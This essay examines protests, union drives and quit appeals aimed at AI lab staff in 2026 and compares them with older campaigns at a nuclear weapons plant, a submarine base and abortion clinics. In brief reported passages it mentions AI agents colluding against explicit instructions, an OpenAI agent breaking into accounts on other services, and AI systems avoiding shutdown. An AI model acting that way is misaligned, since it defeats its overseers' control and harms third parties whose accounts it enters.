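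Google turned down voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The parties had 20 working days, which they could extend. Muvija M (2026) explains in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that if the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition.

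The ballot of the wider staff had still not taken place on 1 December, but Steinhorn (2026) wrote that day in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it was coming soon. The number of people it would cover had risen to 1,200. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no, though the organizers also hope more than half of the office will vote. It is unclear whether the ballot results from a deal at Acas or an application to the Committee.

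Even a clear win might not give the members what they most want. In May a DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Management now argues that staff can't negotiate at all over which contracts and technologies they work on. That argument has some merit, because British law generally lets a union force an employer to bargain only over those three subjects. Google could still agree to discuss military work, but the unions would have to persuade it.

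### What a research strike would do

The CWU's campaign also included the idea of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. None has been reported so far. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been part of the union effort before resigning in October over the military contracts, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

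The reason to stop work on Gemini instead of on military projects is that most engineers who help the Pentagon never get a military assignment they could refuse. Somebody who makes Gemini better at reading images also makes it better at analysing drone footage. The ZNetwork writer argues roughly that modern models are so general that engineers can contribute to a weapon without intending to.

If that's right, the individual right to refuse would protect the consciences of the few people whose managers ask them to do military work, but the army would get much the same model. A research strike could slow the model's development if enough people joined. Striking would be much harder for them than refusing, because they would have to stop doing work they may be proud of, and in Britain strikers generally need a formal union ballot to be protected from dismissal.

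Liguori had already tried a form of refusal on her own. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using a mixture of sick leave and holiday. This kept her from contributing for a while, but her leave would run out, and Google could easily manage without one engineer.

Employees disagree about how much pressure a larger group could apply. Those who spoke to Steinhorn think they have a lot of leverage because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Current and former Google employees had told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position. Both could be true if, as Turner guessed, losing a few star employees would hurt Google much more than losing ordinary engineers. The employees have in mind the precedent of Project Maven,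 a Pentagon contract Google gave up in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned.

### The part outsiders played at DeepMind

The CWU is partly an outsider itself. John Chadfield, its national officer for tech workers, doesn't work at DeepMind, but he signed the letter to management and spoke to the press on behalf of members who did, after they had voted. The protesters at OpenAI didn't need permission from the employees they shouted at, and had no way of finding out what those employees would have wanted them to say.

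The union also offered to have professional negotiators take members' complaints to Google without revealing who made them. An OpenAI engineer who quit, as the chalk messages urged, would have been out of a job, and QuitGPT had not promised to help.

No Tech for Apartheid is the outside campaign most likely to have influenced DeepMind's staff. The group of tech workers and activists had campaigned against the Project Nimbus contract for years before the union bid, and may well have persuaded some of them that the contract was a scandal. However, the ZNetwork writer attributes the union bid to Google's broken promise, the war in Gaza and the company's failure to listen. Neither that account nor the CWU's statement names a campaign group or mentions Michaël Trazzi's hunger strike outside DeepMind's office the previous September, which was about a different danger.

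Two of the organizers told Steinhorn that they had borrowed from an outside movement, the "faceless" student movement in Serbia, which had no public leader. The model makes sense for people who are afraid of their employer, because management can't identify a leader to single out.

In November 2026, after a change in the law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let the union Prospect recruit at its British offices, including the one at King's Cross (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect isn't one of the two unions in the DeepMind bid. Its recruiters will be able to talk at length with Google staff inside the offices, whereas QuitGPT had to approach OpenAI employees on the sidewalk as they left work.

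### Risk and results

Speaking publicly was especially risky at DeepMind. Liguori published the employment agreement for its researchers, which forbids them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. She told Steinhorn that she had found nothing so restrictive at any other frontier lab. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with this restriction among staff in London. A protester who urged a DeepMind researcher to speak out might therefore have been asking them to breach their contract, probably without knowing it.

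Joining a union or signing a letter is safer but still carries some risk. Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after No Tech for Apartheid sit-ins at its American offices. The DeepMind employees who talk to journalists mostly do so anonymously, and McLaughlin and Gao took a larger personal risk at OpenAI by using their names. Resigning guarantees a personal loss rather than just risking one. The people chanting on 3 March faced none of these risks or losses, which may be why an employee would find their advice irritating even if it was good.

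Neither company has given up its military contract. DeepMind's organizers have a ballot coming, and Steinhorn reports that the company wants to amend the lifelong clause because of Liguori's publicity. She heard this from Liguori and from union supporters, who also described management as "timid", so the change is uncertain until the new contracts appear. OpenAI, where no union was involved, changed its terms within three days. The DeepMind staff may be building something more durable, but so far a loose mix of letter-signers, critics and angry customers has won the quicker concession on military use.

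The two cases differ too much to show whether unions work worse than public embarrassment or better than crowds. OpenAI had just taken a contract that its rival had lost by standing on principle, its users could quickly switch to that rival, and Altman had said on the record that he agreed with the rival. Google was in a less awkward position and has far more money. Labour law also differs. An American employer can usually dismiss an engineer who refuses an assignment, while Britain has an official route to union recognition even if the employer objects.

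The grievance matters more for anyone who wants to use the union organizing at DeepMind as a model for stopping AI altogether. Employees who oppose a military contract can get it dropped and keep their jobs. The ZNetwork writer is proud of colleagues' work on extreme weather, energy grids and Alzheimer's, and wants to do more of it. A union that demanded an end to frontier development would ask many members to vote against their own work.

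One of the DeepMind employees was more hopeful, telling Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worry more about extinction than about war departments, and that this fear might be enough to start a union movement in the US. The employee said some people at Anthropic were already getting interested in organizing, though the motive the employee mentioned was the concentration of power inside the company, which a union could also try to bargain over.

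## The 2026 marches and the November protests at Anthropic

On 21 March 2026, eighteen days after QuitGPT's rally at OpenAI, Stop the AI Race, a group whose marches Michaël Trazzi announces, led a larger crowd between San Francisco's labs to ask them to stop developing more powerful AI. Hundreds of people marched again in July. In November, protesters gathered outside a single lab, Anthropic, and objected mainly to one kind of research.

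### Two marches past the labs

In March, nearly 200 people, according to Futurism, rallied outside Anthropic and then walked to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi called it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", which is plausible, since the earlier pickets at OpenAI had drawn a few dozen people at most.

The route took the marchers to three labs in one day, so they could make the same request of each. This suited the group's demand for a conditional pause, because one company's promise has no effect until the others make it too.

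Futurism reported that the marchers wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit to a pause, but left out their condition that the other labs stop too. An Anthropic employee who read only that story would have thought the marchers wanted the company to stop alone, as Guido Reichstadter had wanted during his hunger strike. Reichstadter was also in the crowd, which probably added to the confusion.

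Trazzi told reporters, as he had argued in London, that a pause was needed because of the danger of AI systems that build more capable ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and by November stopping it was many protesters' only demand.

On 11 July hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows them crossing the Fourth Street bridge behind a "Stop the AI Race" banner. Other marchers carried a banner that read "AI is not inevitable". The march went to Google DeepMind this time instead of xAI, though a pause by all the major labs would presumably have to include both.

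Both marches took place on a Saturday, when people with jobs could more easily attend but few lab employees would have been at their desks. The marchers were addressing chief executives and the press. Futurism, relying on another outlet, mentioned former tech workers and researchers in the March crowd but didn't say whether any had worked at a frontier lab. Current employees could have joined the July march unnoticed, but none is known to have done so.

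None of the labs is known to have replied to either march.

### Bengio's appeal to researchers

On 8 October 2026, Transformer published Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which made a request the marchers had not. Bengio was also an outsider, but he had much more standing among researchers. He is a computer scientist in Montreal who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's models. He addressed his essay "to the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

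He starts by admitting that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and that he told himself others would fix any serious danger in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this. He asks readers whether they are making the same mistake, which is easier to hear than an accusation from someone who never faced the choice.

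Bengio then argues that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with preparing the next model for release. The labs' leaders understand the danger. A week earlier, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had given speeches much like his at the UN Security Council, where Altman said, "We have a choice in front of us." Yet the labs have kept pushing towards RSI and have released AI agents that collude with each other against explicit instructions. Bengio concludes that the chief executives are not acting as if they believe they have a choice.

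Bengio then responds to the usual reasons for racing. One is that China must not reach RSI before the United States. Another is that each American company thinks it must get there before its rivals because only it would use the technology morally. Bengio argues that no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, so they would be dangerous whoever built them first. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to, so he turns to the researchers themselves.

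Finally, Bengio offers lab employees an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and Bengio says there is a plan to secure billions more. LawZero and groups like it still lack time and people. He writes that anyone who truly prioritizes safety should accept that "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies".

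This is a much better appeal than "Quit your job!", because it gives reasons and suggests another job. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he is recruiting for his own organization. His appeal would not satisfy Stop AI, because he describes LawZero as running its own race and is not asking anyone to stop building AI.

His conclusion is harsher than his opening. Early on, he says he isn't judging those who stay and admits they have real reasons to, including access to information and resources that the public lacks. He asks them only to reflect honestly. But he concludes that everyone who *truly* prioritizes safety should leave, which seems to imply that an employee who reflects honestly and stays doesn't truly prioritize it.

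The argument also has a gap, because a safety researcher could agree with Bengio that no lab can build these systems safely, expect the labs to go ahead anyway, and want to be there to find the worst flaws. To persuade that person, Bengio needs to show that they would do more good at LawZero or that their departure would slow the lab down. His account of LawZero's funding and plans helps with the first. He says little about the second, even though he says LawZero needs time. A safety researcher who moves there helps LawZero but probably doesn't delay the labs. An engineer who makes models more powerful might help LawZero and delay the labs by moving, but is less likely to think that an essay for people who prioritize safety applies to them.

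### The case for staying

No lab employee is known to have answered Bengio publicly, so the case for staying has to come from what employees have said at other times. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from a large charitable funder and discussed safety-focused people who work at AI companies. His new job, for which Holly Elmore called him a sellout, was to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the written principles meant to guide it. Only someone at Anthropic can help write that document and see how the model changes, though outsiders can criticize it. Bengio's admission about information and resources applies directly to a job like this.

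Other employees stayed and criticized the industry from inside. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff who remained there publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). They did this a month before Bengio's essay, so they weren't replying to him, but they complicate his picture of the people who stay. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. These staff did not keep their heads down, since they publicly agreed with a departing critic. Bengio could answer that a company can easily tolerate employees who warn of catastrophe but keep working there.

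*The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, who wrote that anxious employees had begun asking whether Anthropic should stop training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI and others would follow, which goes further than a conditional pause. Amodei rejected the idea. According to Sun, he told staff that Anthropic could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot" and urged them to stop listening to outside activists.

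A chief executive has little reason to give that advice unless he thinks outside arguments are reaching some of his staff. Amodei's remark is therefore better evidence of this than any protester's account of conversations on the sidewalk. It is much less clear which activists he meant. He may have meant marchers, writers, former colleagues or personal friends, and some employees had presumably reached the same view on their own.

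### The day Anthropic listed its shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, in the largest public offering ever. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day. AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports a crowd of around a hundred in the rain. Others protested in New York. The turnout was respectable for a wet workday, especially since, according to Tadepalli, the organizers had planned the event only a couple of days in advance.

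Employees were more likely to meet these protesters than they had been to meet the Saturday marchers. The date also guaranteed press attention. The listing mattered to the protesters' argument because a company with public shareholders has more people to answer to if it slows down. Six weeks earlier, Bengio had named shareholders as one of the constraints on the labs' leaders. Staff who owned shares also now had more money at stake.

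The main slogan was "Ban RSI". According to KQED, some protesters wanted Anthropic and other companies to impose the ban, while signs such as "regulate AI now" were evidently meant for governments. People in the crowd also worried about a financial bubble.

Anthropic itself acknowledges the danger the protesters warned about. It writes on its website that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that earlier in November Anthropic had told US regulators, in the paperwork for its share sale, that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI.

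A ban on RSI sounds easier for an employee to support than a halt to all development, because most people at the company could keep their jobs. But it would be hard to define what the ban covers. According to TechSpot, Anthropic said in June that Claude could already run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. A strict ban might forbid Claude from running those experiments, which would change many researchers' daily work, while a loose one might apply only when Claude also chooses the experiments, and by then much of the work would already be automated.

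Police arrested about four people outside the building. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, also reported arrests there.

Coxon, who had resigned two months earlier, was in the crowd. David Krueger, who had spoken at QuitGPT's rally in March, gave a speech. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) also mentions AI researchers among the protesters. Coxon's presence made this protest different from the earlier ones at Anthropic because people inside could see someone they had recently worked with, though how they reacted is unknown.

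### Was the protest too friendly?

Karthik Tadepalli thought the protest was encouraging but "way too friendly to Anthropic", judging mostly by its signs. One read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", as if the company had let down a friend. Another read "What did METR see?", a joke for people who know that METR tests AI models. Almost no one walking past would understand a third, "hold swarm help peer ban RSI".

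Tadepalli was also bothered by the end of one speech, when the speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant RSI. He thought the correction had ruined a powerful line.

Tadepalli blames the friendship between protesters and staff. Michel Justen, who reported on the protest, quotes someone named Hu: "It's conflicting because we actually like these people". Hu respected the staff's character but thought well-meaning people had often done great harm through naivety or motivated reasoning. Tadepalli sympathizes, but warns that being friends with employees doesn't make their employer a friend, and he takes Amodei's advice about activists as proof. He also fears that a reporter who sees protesters joking with their target will think the protest is a family squabble, and that the public will then see no urgency in it.

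Tadepalli draws on his experience as an organizer of the 2022 University of California graduate students' strike to answer the objection that a harsher protest might drive away the employees most likely to help. Many students liked their advisers and worried that striking would damage the relationship. The organizers didn't soften their message, but they explained that the dispute was with the university, not with individuals, and the professors he talked to understood. He expects good people at Anthropic to understand too.

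The comparison has limits. A professor could support the strike and return to the same research when it ended, whereas a ban on RSI would permanently stop some of what Anthropic's researchers do. The professors also knew the strikers and needed them back at work. Most Anthropic employees don't depend on the people outside, so they lose very little by walking away from a conversation that feels hostile.

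Friendliness also has advantages. Employees can dismiss a stranger who calls the company evil more easily than one who quotes its own promise and asks what happened to it. They can also raise that question at work, as with PauseAI's complaint about Google's broken commitments, which is much harder to do with "Shut it down". The protesters did have sympathizers inside, since some staff had already endorsed Coxon's warning. Even Amodei's advice to ignore activists, which Tadepalli reads as a reason to stop being nice, could mean that friendly contact was having some effect.

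The press coverage doesn't support his fear about a family squabble either. AFP put "We don't want to die" in its headline, and KQED reported the call for a ban and the arrests. Reporters seem to have understood that the protesters were serious.

Tadepalli is right about the private jokes, though, which did nothing for the public and probably little for staff. The speaker's correction is harder to judge. It weakened the line, but it was accurate, and an employee who was listening would have learned that the demand was to end one kind of research, not the company. Protesters can be blunt about what Anthropic is doing and still be courteous to its employees, which is roughly what Tadepalli's own account of the strike describes.

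### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He had protested at both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. Some news reports put him on his third day on 27 November, but he must have started on the 23rd, because his daily updates began that day and a sign beside him on the 30th read "Day 8". Another sign carried the demand that Anthropic stop doing "really stupid idea", which has the same initials as recursive self-improvement.

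A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him on the second day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with him around a table set with empty plates.

Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one were met. Anthropic could meet two by itself. It could put a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could halt all AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries. Governments could meet two others, by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or by using executive powers in California or Washington to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.

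The other four don't depend on anyone giving in. Callender would stop if he decided his time was better spent elsewhere, such as on improving human cognition, or if his health fell below limits he had set. He would also stop if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours. Having these other reasons to stop is safer for him, because he is less likely than Reichstadter to feel he must continue until his demand is met. It may also make it easier for Anthropic to wait.

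None of the conditions calls for staff to resign or refuse work. An ordinary employee could still do more about the product notice than about any other demand, because they could propose it to colleagues without asking anyone to stop working. Callender wants the notice to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down. It would also cover how long researchers have worried about extinction and mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on other companies' services.

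Anthropic would dislike the headline, but it has already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. An employee could reasonably ask why Claude's users don't get the same warning.

Callender says he has spoken to several Anthropic employees and that they were sympathetic. The claim appears in InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on other sites' reports. He says the same about people he took to be from a16z, a venture capital firm.

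This is weak evidence. The Ukrainian item gets at least one of his other remarks wrong. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days", which is a threat. In the Ukrainian version, he wants to avoid fasting that long to spare the company bad publicity. Even if he did say employees were sympathetic, they may have felt sorry for him without agreeing with him, like the DeepMind staff Trazzi met. No employee has confirmed the conversations.

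Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Davis asked about the strike. Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), and no one has since reported that he has stopped. If Anthropic puts up the notice, he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI.

### The pretraining delay

On the eighth day of Callender's fast, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that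 makes models more powerful.

That waiting period comes closest to what the protesters wanted, because it slightly slows the use of one model to help build the next. Amodei also proposed a law that might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used this way, but he still opposes a general pause. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

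Nothing in the public record ties the delay to the protests. The announcement came 11 days after the listing-day protest, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. Sun's essay also came out the day before the protest, and by then he was already telling staff that Anthropic could pace itself. The company's finding that it had passed its own RSI threshold is a more direct explanation than a protest of a hundred people.

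The protests could still have contributed indirectly, through the employees who were asking Amodei to stop. He may have offered a delay partly to reassure them, and some of them may have been listening to activists. Only someone who took part in the decision could confirm this, and nobody has. Amodei would have found it awkward to credit the activists, since he had told those employees to ignore them. His announcement met none of Callender's eight conditions.

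## Earlier campaigns that asked workers to quit: weapons plants and abortion clinics

Activists were asking people to quit their jobs on moral grounds decades before anyone protested outside an AI lab. In 1981 a Catholic bishop asked workers who assembled nuclear weapons in Texas to quit. Peace campaigners have handed out leaflets at a submarine base in Washington state since the 1970s, and anti-abortion groups urge clinic workers across the United States to leave. Some of these campaigns offered money or help finding work, and some counted the people who left.

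### The bishop and the bomb plant

Leroy Matthiesen became bishop of Amarillo, in the Texas Panhandle, in 1980. For most of the previous decade he had been the priest of the parish that contained Pantex, the final assembly plant for every American nuclear warhead. He recalled in U.S. Catholic's *Let's drop the bomb* that parishioners sometimes came to him with doubts about working there, and that he tried to reassure them. In 1981, before Matthiesen had said anything in public, a deacon who worked at the plant came with his wife to ask whether the job was morally acceptable.

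That August the Reagan administration decided to build the neutron bomb, which is designed to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. Matthiesen responded with a statement, which the Texas Observer's *Amarillo Bishop Says 'Resign'* (1981) printed in full. He spent nearly all of it arguing against the arms race, and in one sentence he urged people who made nuclear bombs to "consider what they are doing", resign and look for peaceful work. About 2,400 people worked at Pantex.

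Matthiesen also set up a Solidarity Peace Fund for workers who left, and a local charity, Catholic Family Services, offered to help them find jobs. Many Pantex employees retaliated by cancelling their donations to the United Way, which funded some of the charity's other programmes but not the job counselling. In February 1982 the charity returned $10,000 that Matthiesen had donated, although he hadn't earmarked it for Pantex workers. It continued the counselling and, according to The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982), had received "several calls" from employees interested in other work.

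Only one worker is known to have accepted the offer. Dear's *Bishop Matthiesen, Teacher of Peace* identifies him as Eloy Ramos, who worked on the dock where the plant loaded weapons onto trucks and trains. Ramos left with the diocese's help and started a fence business. Many years later he told Dear he was glad he had left, but Dear doesn't explain what persuaded him to go. The other callers may have stayed at the plant, or found new jobs without telling the bishop.

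Money was one reason so few left. *How Much Is Enough?* (Holley, 1982) reports that Pantex paid well and was the largest industrial employer in the Panhandle. The local paper was then reporting national unemployment of 9.8% and two nearby plant closures that would eliminate about 262 jobs. A worker who resigned could get temporary help from the fund but probably couldn't find another job as good.

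Pride mattered too. *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a scholarly history of the plant, describes workers who believed they were defending the country and neighbours who thought more highly of Pantex families than of others. People accused Matthiesen of being a Russian spy, even though he was a Texas farm boy who had spent his whole career in the area. The outside protesters who came later had even less standing, because many locals depended on the plant and thought strangers should stay out of the region's affairs.

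Matthiesen said he had mostly achieved his aim of making people think about the issue. That was a reasonable claim, because the bishops of Texas unanimously backed him, and some people credited them with pushing the national bishops towards their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons. A year after the appeal, the plant had not shrunk and employed about 2,500 people. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that local people by then regarded the episode as "pretty much history".

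### Leaflets at Bangor

The campaign at Bangor followed a resignation. Robert Aldridge, who worked for the weapons maker Lockheed, quit after a crisis of conscience about Trident, a new system of submarines carrying nuclear missiles. He then visited Jim and Shelley Douglass, two peace activists who had almost given up protesting. The Nuclear Resister's *History of Nonviolent Resistance to Trident in the Pacific Northwest* (2015) describes him showing them on a map where the submarines would be based. Shelley Douglass said his story had moved them, and they soon began to organize.

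Jim Douglass told Messman in *The Auschwitz of Puget Sound* that he came to see everyone who worked at the base as a potential Aldridge, so the activists tried to get to know the workers. One summer a group borrowed land nearby, lived there together and handed out leaflets at the base every day. That autumn seven people bought land near the base and founded the Ground Zero centre, according to Peace Magazine's *Ground Zero*. War Is Crime's *Remembering Nuclear Bombings by Resisting Nuclear Weapons* reports that in the campaign's 35th year volunteers were still at the gates, with about 200 leaflets headed "CAN WE TALK?", each with a paper crane attached.

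It is hard to say how many workers left. The number may be close to half a dozen, although Satyagraha Foundation's *Life at Ground Zero of the Nuclear Arms Race*, a very sympathetic account, credits the activists' friendliness with influencing "many" to resign.

The best-known is Father Dave Becker, the base's chaplain. In June 1981 the archbishop of Seattle, Raymond Hunthausen, called Bangor "the Auschwitz of Puget Sound". Becker later came to dinner at the Douglasses' home beside the base and asked them what it meant to be the chaplain of such a place. He eventually resigned. The archbishop's words had evidently troubled him already, but he chose to discuss them with the activists next door, which he might have found harder if he had known them only as people who shouted at the gate.

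Becker's departure did not stop the submarines. By the summer of 1982 the activists had spent nine years trying to keep the first one out of Bangor, and according to a University of Washington history, most of them knew they were about to fail. Courts fined or jailed some of the demonstrators. It is much less clear how the Navy treated employees who took leaflets, or what their neighbours thought of them. The protests continue, and some involve more than friendly conversation. In August 2025 demonstrators blocked the main gate during the early rush hour and police arrested six of them, according to Ground Zero Center for Nonviolent Action's *Six arrested at Bangor Trident nuclear submarine base* (2025).

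### Counting clinic workers who quit

Matthiesen's successor in Amarillo, John Yanta, also asked local Catholics to quit their jobs, in this case at family planning clinics and Planned Parenthood, the largest American provider of abortions. *A Tale of Two Bishops* (Schaeffer, 1999) doesn't report whether anyone quit. Two national anti-abortion groups have since made similar appeals and published running totals of the workers who left.

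40 Days for Life volunteers pray outside abortion clinics for 40 days at a time, usually in spring and autumn. About five years after the first national campaign in 2007, the group's count of clinic workers who had quit stood at 69, according to National Catholic Register's *Abortion Workers No More*. Figures in 40 Days for Life's *Day 35 abortion workers quitting Friday* later brought the total to 268. Resignations are rare relative to the number of vigils. Christian Headlines' *5 Abortion Workers Quit, 738 Unborn Babies Saved* reports five from an autumn campaign in 855 cities, or about one for every 170 cities.

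The total appears to rest on reports from local vigil leaders, such as one from Michigan cited in Catholic Exchange's *More Abortion Workers Quit with Pro-Lifers' Help*. The criteria for counting a worker are also unclear. The organization says the workers quit in response to a vigil, but Catholic Exchange counted those who quit "at 40 Days for Life locations", which could include a receptionist who moved to another city for unrelated reasons.

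The case of Abby Johnson, number 26 on the list, shows how hard it is to tell why someone quit. She directed a Planned Parenthood clinic in Bryan, Texas, until 2009, and says she changed her mind after watching an abortion on an ultrasound screen. Planned Parenthood disputes parts of her story. If her version is right, something she saw at work changed her mind, and the campaigners were there when she wanted to leave. Becker's dinner with the Douglasses was fairly similar.

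Johnson founded the other group, And Then There Were None, in 2012. She told The Washington Times (2013) that it had helped 85 workers leave by that November. The Stream's *Organization Devotes Itself to Convincing Abortion Workers to Quit* later reported 419, plus seven doctors, and 40 Days for Life's *Abby Johnson on what to say to abortion workers* credits her with 700. Adding these figures to the 40 Days for Life total could count some workers twice, because a worker could quit during a vigil and then go to Johnson for help.

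Elizabeth Toledo, a former vice president of Planned Parenthood, said in GBH's *The Anti-Abortion Group That's Urging Clinic Workers to Quit Their Jobs* (2018) that the numbers "just don't add up", and noted that only about a dozen former workers had publicly expressed regret. Johnson's group replied that many others were ashamed or afraid of their old employers. That may be true, but outsiders can't check most of the cases.

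The best independent evidence comes from Dorothy Brown, who ran a clinic in Tampa and had no reason to help the group. She confirmed that several of her workers had left with its help. Brown thought many of them had wanted to quit and still get a temporary paycheck, while Johnson thought money was the main motive for only a few.

Even accurate totals wouldn't show how many workers the campaigns had persuaded. The director of an Ohio clinic told The Washington Times that young staff often leave after a few years to go back to school, and nobody collects national figures on turnover. The campaigns don't seem to have emptied many clinics. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that supports abortion rights, found that the number of clinics fell by 2% between March 2024 and the end of 2025, and lists staffing as only one of several difficulties clinics faced.

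### Help and harassment

And Then There Were None offers more practical help than any of the AI campaigns. It gives workers who quit temporary financial support, improves their résumés, and invites them to retreats where they can talk to other former clinic workers. Annette Lancaster, who had managed a clinic in North Carolina, said the group covered a couple of months' salary and a few other expenses. Planned Parenthood said it had fired her over her performance. A conservative legal organization also offers free lawyers to workers who fear trouble over leaving.

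Noemi Padilla, a nurse at the Tampa clinic, said the work had begun to trouble her conscience. According to And Then There Were None, she had recommended the group to several colleagues before she called it herself, and she had a new job the day after she called. She seems to have needed help leaving much more than she needed an argument for it.

Some activists also use the threat of prosecution. After the Philadelphia abortion doctor Kermit Gosnell and several of his employees went to prison, billboards near clinics in Delaware read, "Don't Let Your Job Put You In Prison." Another group prepared postcards for more than 600 clinics about the risk of prosecution for fraud and other crimes. Such messages might frighten a worker who has seen something illegal, but they are likely to feel like an insult to everyone else.

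Clinic directors told The Washington Times that their staff shrugged off the protesters. Tammi Kromenaker, who ran North Dakota's only abortion clinic, described the reaction to the fliers as "Pfft, give me a break." But directors have an incentive to sound confident, and other evidence suggests the pressure hurts workers. In early findings from a University of Michigan pilot project, half of the clinic workers had experienced verbal or physical harassment, and 89% felt unappreciated by society. Toledo didn't think Johnson's campaign would reduce access to abortion, but she thought it added to the stress on people who stayed.

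The stress doesn't reliably make clinic workers leave. One worker interviewed for WNYC Studios' *The Last Abortion Clinic in Mississippi* stayed away for a while after protesters learned the worker's identity. The worker then took a job outside the state but planned to keep coming back to the clinic. In *Living in the Crosshairs*, Cohen and Connon's book based on interviews with harassed providers, a worker called Kristina said that perhaps nobody else would want her job, and added, "I don't want them to win."

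A volunteer who prays quietly on the sidewalk hasn't harassed anyone, and 40 Days for Life describes its vigils as peaceful. But a worker arriving at a clinic may not know which people outside are safe. That worry has probably grown since January 2025, when President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the federal law against obstructing clinics. The Justice Department then said it would prosecute such cases only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to Mother Jones' *Inside the Latest and Scariest Iteration of America's Endless Abortion Wars* (2026).

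### What carries over to the labs

The older campaigns had the most success with people who already had doubts. Many AI lab staff have doubts too, but doubts don't always lead people to quit. At the Pantex weapons plant, workers had been taking theirs to a priest for years, and all but one apparently stayed.

AI protesters have also spent much less time with the people they want to persuade. Ground Zero's founders lived beside the base, and a clinic worker may pass the same volunteers for 40 days. QuitGPT's rally at OpenAI lasted two hours. Reichstadter spent 30 days outside Anthropic, but he was on hunger strike and would have been able to give little practical help to an employee who wanted to leave. Activists who share friends with lab staff may have more success talking to them over dinner, as the Douglasses did.

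Pay is the largest difference. Two months' salary can support a clinic worker until the next job. It would mean little to a researcher whose lab pays partly in shares that vest over several years, because someone who resigns early normally loses any unvested shares. For a senior researcher, these could be worth more than a campaign could raise. Anthropic's stock market listing may make quitting easier for some staff and harder for others. Those who already own plenty of shares may soon be able to live without a salary, while those with unvested shares can look up exactly how much money they would lose by leaving.

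Finding another job is much easier for a sought-after researcher than it was for a bomb assembler in the 1982 recession. It may also be easier than it is for a clinic worker, if Johnson is right that many employers won't hire people who have worked for an abortion provider. But the obvious new employer for an AI researcher is another frontier lab, so activists who want development to stop need to offer work outside those labs that the researcher would want. Bengio's invitation to join LawZero is the closest equivalent to Matthiesen's fund, and it has far more money behind it.

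A smaller fund could still help a lab's office workers or junior engineers, who have less saved and fewer job offers, but they are probably also easier to replace. Replacing someone who loads trucks at Pantex is presumably easier than replacing a nurse at a small clinic, which may struggle for weeks without one. If Turner is right about star researchers, a campaign can least afford to support the people whose departure would matter most.

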